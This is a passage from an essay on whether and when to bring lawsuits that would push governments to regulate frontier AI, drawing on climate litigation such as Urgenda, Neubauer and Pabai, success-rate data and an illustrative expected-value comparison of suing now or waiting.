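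Politicians may also take power away from courts they consider too active. In November 2025 Pakistan's parliament amended the constitution to create a new Federal Constitutional Court and moved the main constitutional cases there from the Supreme Court. Justice Shah, who decided Leghari before joining the Supreme Court, resigned in protest. The amendment had far more to do with political power than with climate policy, but claimants still cannot assume that Pakistan's courts will stay as open to public interest cases as they were in Shehla Zia and Leghari.

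### What a ruling could still achieve

None of these countries can tell an American developer how to train a model, but each controls access to its own market. How much that control matters depends on whether the authorities use it. India's technology ministry told the Gujarat court that it had sent 94 notices about unlawful content to X since 2024 and received formal answers to only 13 (The Pioneer's *Gujarat HC issues notices to Meta, X, Google over PIL*). Brazil's Supreme Federal Court blocked X on 30 August 2024 after the company defied court orders. X paid its fines, appointed a legal representative and was back online in October.

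A frontier developer would probably respond to a similar threat from Brazil or India, because both have so many users. But it could comply by withdrawing a model or adding safeguards only in that country, so people elsewhere might not benefit.

Legislation would last longer than a block. A court deadline in Brazil could move the AI bill already before Congress up the agenda. In India, a committee's report could give parliament a draft, though the Vishaka precedent suggests that a law might take many years.

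A ruling could also influence judges in other countries. In Shehla Zia, the Pakistani court based its broad reading of the right to life partly on Indian cases (14, 15). Rodríguez-Garavito counts 467 rights-based climate cases filed by the end of 2024, before 50 national courts and 13 regional or international bodies, and describes how new legal norms spread among them. A decision that the right to life requires independent checks on frontier AI would not bind a Dutch or German court, but claimants there could cite it to show that a court had accepted the argument.

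## When to sue, and the cost of losing

Claimants who sue over frontier AI too early may lose because their evidence is thin, and the defeat may leave later claimants worse off. Judges in other countries can cite a defeat as easily as a victory, and judges in the same country may have to follow it. But if claimants wait for stronger evidence, a court order may come too late to matter.

### How long a case takes

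Urgenda served its summons in November 2013 and won the final judgment in December 2019, just over six years later. Neubauer took only about two and a half years, from November 2018 to April 2021, because a constitutional complaint goes to a single court. An AI claim filed in January 2027 would get a ruling in mid-2029 on Neubauer's timetable, or a final judgment in early 2033 on Urgenda's.

Some forecasters expect the decisive developments sooner. The AI Futures Project wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. But Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. If they are right, a judgment in 2029 could still be very useful.

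Urgenda also got an order well before the six years were up. The Hague District Court ruled on 24 June 2015, 19 months after the summons, and its order applied while the state appealed. On that timetable, an AI claimant could have an order by August 2028.

Courts can also skip stages. Ireland's Supreme Court took the national climate case directly from the High Court and decided it in July 2020, less than three years after the claimants filed. In the Netherlands, a trial judge can put a legal question directly to the Supreme Court, which could settle early whether the state has any duty to regulate AI.

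### Could interim relief close the gap?

A court can grant interim relief, a temporary order that applies until it decides the case. Dutch judges can act quickly. In the dispute over F-35 parts for Israel, an appeal court ordered the state to stop the exports two months after the first judge had refused.

That order stopped something the state was already doing, but an AI claimant usually wants the state to take new action. A temporary order to create a testing system, for example, would give her nearly everything she could hope to win at trial.

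When asked for a temporary order, Germany's Constitutional Court compares the mistake of refusing one when the complaint later succeeds with the mistake of granting one when it later fails. The comparison seems to favour someone who fears an irreversible catastrophe, but the court is strict about interfering with parliament's work and is unlikely to impose a temporary rule that it could not prescribe in its final judgment.

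Courts are more likely to grant interim relief on smaller requests. A judge might stop a hospital from using an untested model, order the government to preserve or disclose documents, or set an early hearing date. None of these would make up for waiting two years for a general rule.

### How often suits against overall policy succeed

The Grantham Research Institute's *Global Trends in Climate Litigation* (Setzer and Higham, 2026) is the best available record. It counts at least 163 "government framework" cases filed from 2015 to 2025, which challenge climate policy for a whole country or region, as Urgenda and Neubauer did. At least 49 have reached a country's highest court, where 18 outcomes (37 percent) favoured climate action and 31 did not.

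Climate cases against governments do better overall. Setzer and Higham found 215 such cases that had reached a top court, and more than half had positive outcomes. When the 49 framework cases are excluded, the success rate is at least 54 percent.

The 37 percent figure overstates the chance of winning an order like Urgenda's. In the annexes to *Global trends in climate change litigation*, Setzer and Higham (2026) explain that a favourable procedural ruling can count as a positive outcome even if no trial has taken place. They also count a top court's refusal to hear a case as an outcome. Their list of successes includes India's Ranjitsinh ruling, which helped the government more than the petitioners.

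The success rate also varies by region. Courts in South and Southeast Asia often favour climate claimants, while claimants in North America do comparatively badly. Many cases have reached Germany's top courts, but few have succeeded.

An AI claimant should expect worse odds than these at first, because the climate claimants had an international treaty and an agreed way to measure emissions.

### Pabai: a loss that makes the next case harder

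In October 2021, Pabai Pabai and Paul Kabai, elders from two low-lying islands in the Torres Strait, sued the Australian government for negligence on behalf of all Torres Strait Islanders. Their lawyers, Phi Finney McDonald, say they modelled the case on Urgenda. The elders argued that the government owed the islanders a duty of care to base its emission targets on the best available science.

Justice Michael Wigney dismissed the claim on 15 July 2025. The official summary, the Federal Court of Australia's *Pabai v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2025), gives these main reasons for rejecting the argument about targets:

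1. Setting emission targets is a matter of "high or core government policy". Appeal courts had already held that negligence law imposes no duty of care on such decisions, because judges have no proper criterion for assessing them.
2. Even if there were a duty, a reasonable government could consider the economy, society and politics as well as the science.
3. The weak targets had raised the global temperature by an almost immeasurable amount, so the elders could not prove that the targets had materially contributed to the harm.
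4. Australian negligence law does not compensate people for the loss of their culture and traditions.

The first reason would be a serious obstacle to an Australian negligence claim over frontier AI, because whether to license or test models is plainly a question of high policy. The third contradicts the reasoning in Urgenda that no reduction is negligible, and would also make it hard to sue a country that hosts no major developer.

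An earlier defeat, in a case called Sharma, helped produce this one. In 2021 eight teenagers persuaded a judge that the environment minister owed children a duty of care when she decided whether to approve a coal mine extension, but the Full Federal Court overturned that ruling in 2022. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Pabai decision* notes that Wigney's reasoning was similar to the Full Court's.

The islanders appealed. The National Indigenous Times' *Traditional Owners continue fight for climate justice in Torres Strait* reported the start of the four-day hearing before the Full Federal Court in July 2026. On 2 December the Australian Climate Case's campaign page, *Stand with Uncle Paul and Uncle Pabai*, still described the appeal as under way. A second loss would do more damage than the first, because the Full Court's ruling would bind Federal Court judges sitting alone.

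Losing Juliana hurt American climate plaintiffs in the same way, because a judge later relied on it to dismiss Lighthiser. In Germany, failed complaints about the federal states' climate laws led the Constitutional Court to narrow Neubauer nine months after publishing it.

A loss does less damage if the court says little. India's Supreme Court sent its AI petitioners back to the government without deciding whether the state has a duty to regulate AI, so a better-prepared petitioner can still raise that question.

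### Losses that helped later claimants

Wigney also accepted much of the islanders' evidence. He found that when the government set its targets in 2015, 2020 and 2021, it "paid scant if any regard to the best available science". Other claimants and politicians can now cite that finding.

It is harder to show that the case changed policy, because a new government had adopted a higher target in 2022, three years before the judgment.

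A German defeat had a clearer effect. In October 2018 Greenpeace and three families of organic farmers sued the federal government in Berlin. They lost a year later, but the court accepted that the effects of global warming can violate fundamental rights. The Urgenda foundation, which supports climate cases in other countries, considers the ruling an important precedent for Neubauer, in which some of the young people from the Berlin case also took part.

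Another useful loss came in October 2025, when the European Court of Human Rights found that Norway had not violated the Convention by granting oil exploration licences. Setzer and Higham point out that the court still set new procedural duties. Before a state approves oil or gas extraction, it must assess the emissions from burning the fuel, including any it exports. A claimant in an AI case who lost on the main point would still gain a lot from a similar statement that the state must assess the risks of frontier models.

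These examples suggest that claimants should include a factual or procedural point they can win even if the rest of the case fails. They should also publish their evidence, because a court that dismisses a case early may never discuss the evidence.

### A win can provoke resistance

Politicians may resist a judgment they regard as illegitimate. After the European Court of Human Rights ruled for the KlimaSeniorinnen in April 2024, both houses of the Swiss parliament adopted declarations against the judgment, the lower house by 111 votes to 72 on 12 June. They accused the court of judicial activism and saw no need for further action. The Swiss People's Party, the largest in parliament, wanted Switzerland to leave the Council of Europe.

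Switzerland did not leave, and the resistance delayed compliance without overturning the judgment.

Legislators can also pass laws that block climate lawsuits. According to Setzer and Higham, New Zealand's government plans a law to shield companies from climate liability, Bavaria has proposed a similar one for Germany, and a 2026 bill in the US Congress would stop existing climate suits against companies.

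The same could happen with AI. A strong ruling in an American state could help developers persuade Congress to override state law. A strong ruling in Europe could give governments that already want to loosen the AI Act another argument for doing so. A claimant should therefore consider how easily politicians could reverse a win, and whether anyone in the legislature would defend it.

### What would make an AI case stronger

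The Bletchley Declaration already gives claimants an official admission of the danger, but in general terms. A government report on a specific domestic danger would be much better evidence.

**An agreed standard** would help most, because the specimen claim is most likely to fail for lack of one. If governments endorsed independent testing at several summits, or agreed on a level of capability that requires extra safeguards, a court would have a standard to enforce.

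A government that **ignores its own experts** is also easier to sue. Suppose a national testing institute warned ministers that a model could disable water supplies, and they did nothing for a year. The claimant could rely on the institute's warning instead of asking judges to choose between outside experts.

A serious incident would make the danger easier to prove, but it might not help the lawsuit. Parliaments often legislate after a disaster, as Germany's did on nuclear power after Fukushima, and a court could then reasonably wait to see how the new law worked.

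Even without a disaster, claimants may soon learn a good deal about what courts will accept, because appeals are pending in the Shell, Bonaire and Pabai cases. Waiting for those rulings may delay a lawsuit by a year or less.

### Sue now or wait two years?

A simple calculation shows how these considerations fit together. All the figures are illustrative. They come from no survey or court.

Expected value = chance of winning × value of the order − chance of losing × cost of a loss

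Suppose a claimant who sues now has a 20 percent chance of winning. A court order would be worth 100 points, and a loss would subtract 10, mostly because it would make later cases harder to win.

Sue now: 0.20 × 100 − 0.80 × 10 = 12

If she waits two years, better evidence and a clearer standard raise her chance of winning to 35 percent, but the order also arrives two years later. It might still be worth 80 points if AI's effects spread slowly, but only 30 if the most dangerous period comes early.

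Wait, slow progress: 0.35 × 80 − 0.65 × 10 = 21.5

Wait, fast progress: 0.35 × 30 − 0.65 × 10 = 4

Whether to wait depends mainly on how much value the order loses in two years. With these figures, waiting is better only if the later order keeps at least 53 percent of its value. People who accept the shortest forecasts should therefore sue sooner, even with a weaker case.

The case for waiting depends on how much it improves the odds. If her chance of winning rose only to 22 percent, suing now would be better even with slow progress. The cost of losing matters more for whether to sue at all. If a loss cost 30 points instead of 10, suing now would be worth −4, and waiting would be worth 8.5 with slow progress or −9 with fast progress. Someone who expected fast progress would then do better not to sue.

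### Starting with narrow claims

Before bringing a broad suit, the claimant can file a freedom of information request, which costs little and does not require her to prove any danger. She could ask which frontier models the ministries use, what tests they have seen, and what the government's experts have advised. If the government refuses, she may be able to challenge the refusal in court.

Her next step could be a procedural claim, arguing that an authority failed to consider something the law required it to consider. An Australian case shows the advantage of this approach. On 7 October 2026, fifteen months after the islanders lost, a community group won the first climate case in the country's High Court. The judges upheld a decision blocking the extension of a coal mine to 2048 because the planning commission had not considered conditions limiting emissions from burning the exported coal.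 Those emissions made up 98 percent of the project's total (Chen and Clark, 2026, *Australia's top court backs grassroots group in landmark climate case*).

The judges did not have to set an emissions target, because planning law already set out what the commission had to consider. But lawyers quoted in Law360 Australia's *High Court Emission Ruling's Narrow Focus May Blunt Impact* think the narrow legal basis could limit the ruling's wider effect. The commission may now reconsider the project.

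Euronews (2025) reports that challenges to specific projects that ignored climate considerations had a 44 percent success rate in top courts, higher than that of suits against overall policy. But in November 2025 a British judge dismissed a challenge to 32 oil and gas exploration licences because the authorities could update their assessments later.

An AI claimant needs a comparable official decision to challenge. Candidates include a hospital's purchase of an untested model, or a national authority's refusal to ask the European Commission to examine one. In the points used above, a narrow claim might have an even chance of winning an order worth 30, with a loss costing only 2:

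0.50 × 30 − 0.50 × 2 = 14

Bringing a narrow suit first is slightly better than bringing the broad one now, and the documents it produces could improve the odds of a later broad suit. But two or three cases in a row could easily take until the 2030s. A claimant who takes seriously the forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon should prepare the broad claim while the narrow one is still in court.

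### Someone else may file first

Careful litigants cannot stop others from bringing the question to court. Anyone can file in India, and almost anyone can send a complaint to Germany's Constitutional Court. The German collider order came from a poorly prepared complaint, and any claimant who fears human extinction must now address it.

One argument for suing early with the best available case is that a worse case might otherwise set the precedent. But if every careful group reasoned this way, they would bring weak cases themselves. A poorly argued petition may also do little harm, because a court can dismiss it without deciding anything important.

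Being prepared is usually better than filing the first case. A group with experts and a drafted complaint can offer evidence in someone else's case, or ask the judges to decide it on narrow grounds. In the Netherlands, it can also come forward with its own claim.

The first important case might also come from a developer. About 12 percent of the climate cases filed in 2025 opposed climate action, according to Setzer and Higham. If an AI company challenges a safety rule before any campaigner sues, the judges may decide in that case how much danger justifies regulation. Groups that want stricter rules should be ready to defend existing ones too.

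### Does this bypass democracy?

Some people object to the strategy itself, however well a claimant times it. Regulating AI requires choices about jobs, research, national security and how much risk to accept. Voters can replace a parliament that chooses badly, but not a court. A broad right to protection from AI could also let opponents delay useful technology through lawsuits, as opponents of railways and power lines do through environmental reviews. Bookman and colleagues, who see democratic benefits in climate litigation, also warn that relying too heavily on judges can strain the separation of powers.

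The usual defence of these lawsuits is that a constitution limits what majorities may do, and that courts protect people who cannot protect themselves through elections. This argument is strong for the Torres Strait Islanders, a small minority whose homes may disappear, but weaker for AI, because a catastrophe would also threaten the majority, who can vote for stricter rules.

A better reply is that voters cannot judge a danger the government has not studied or will not discuss. A court order to publish test results or explain a policy gives voters more control and leaves the decision to parliament, whereas an order prescribing a licensing system takes much of that decision away from parliament.

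The objection also affects when to sue. A suit demanding a particular AI law is hard to defend while parliament is seriously debating one, and campaigners would do better to lobby. They have a stronger case for going to court when ministers have acknowledged the danger for years but refuse to say what they are doing about it and have put no proposal before parliament.
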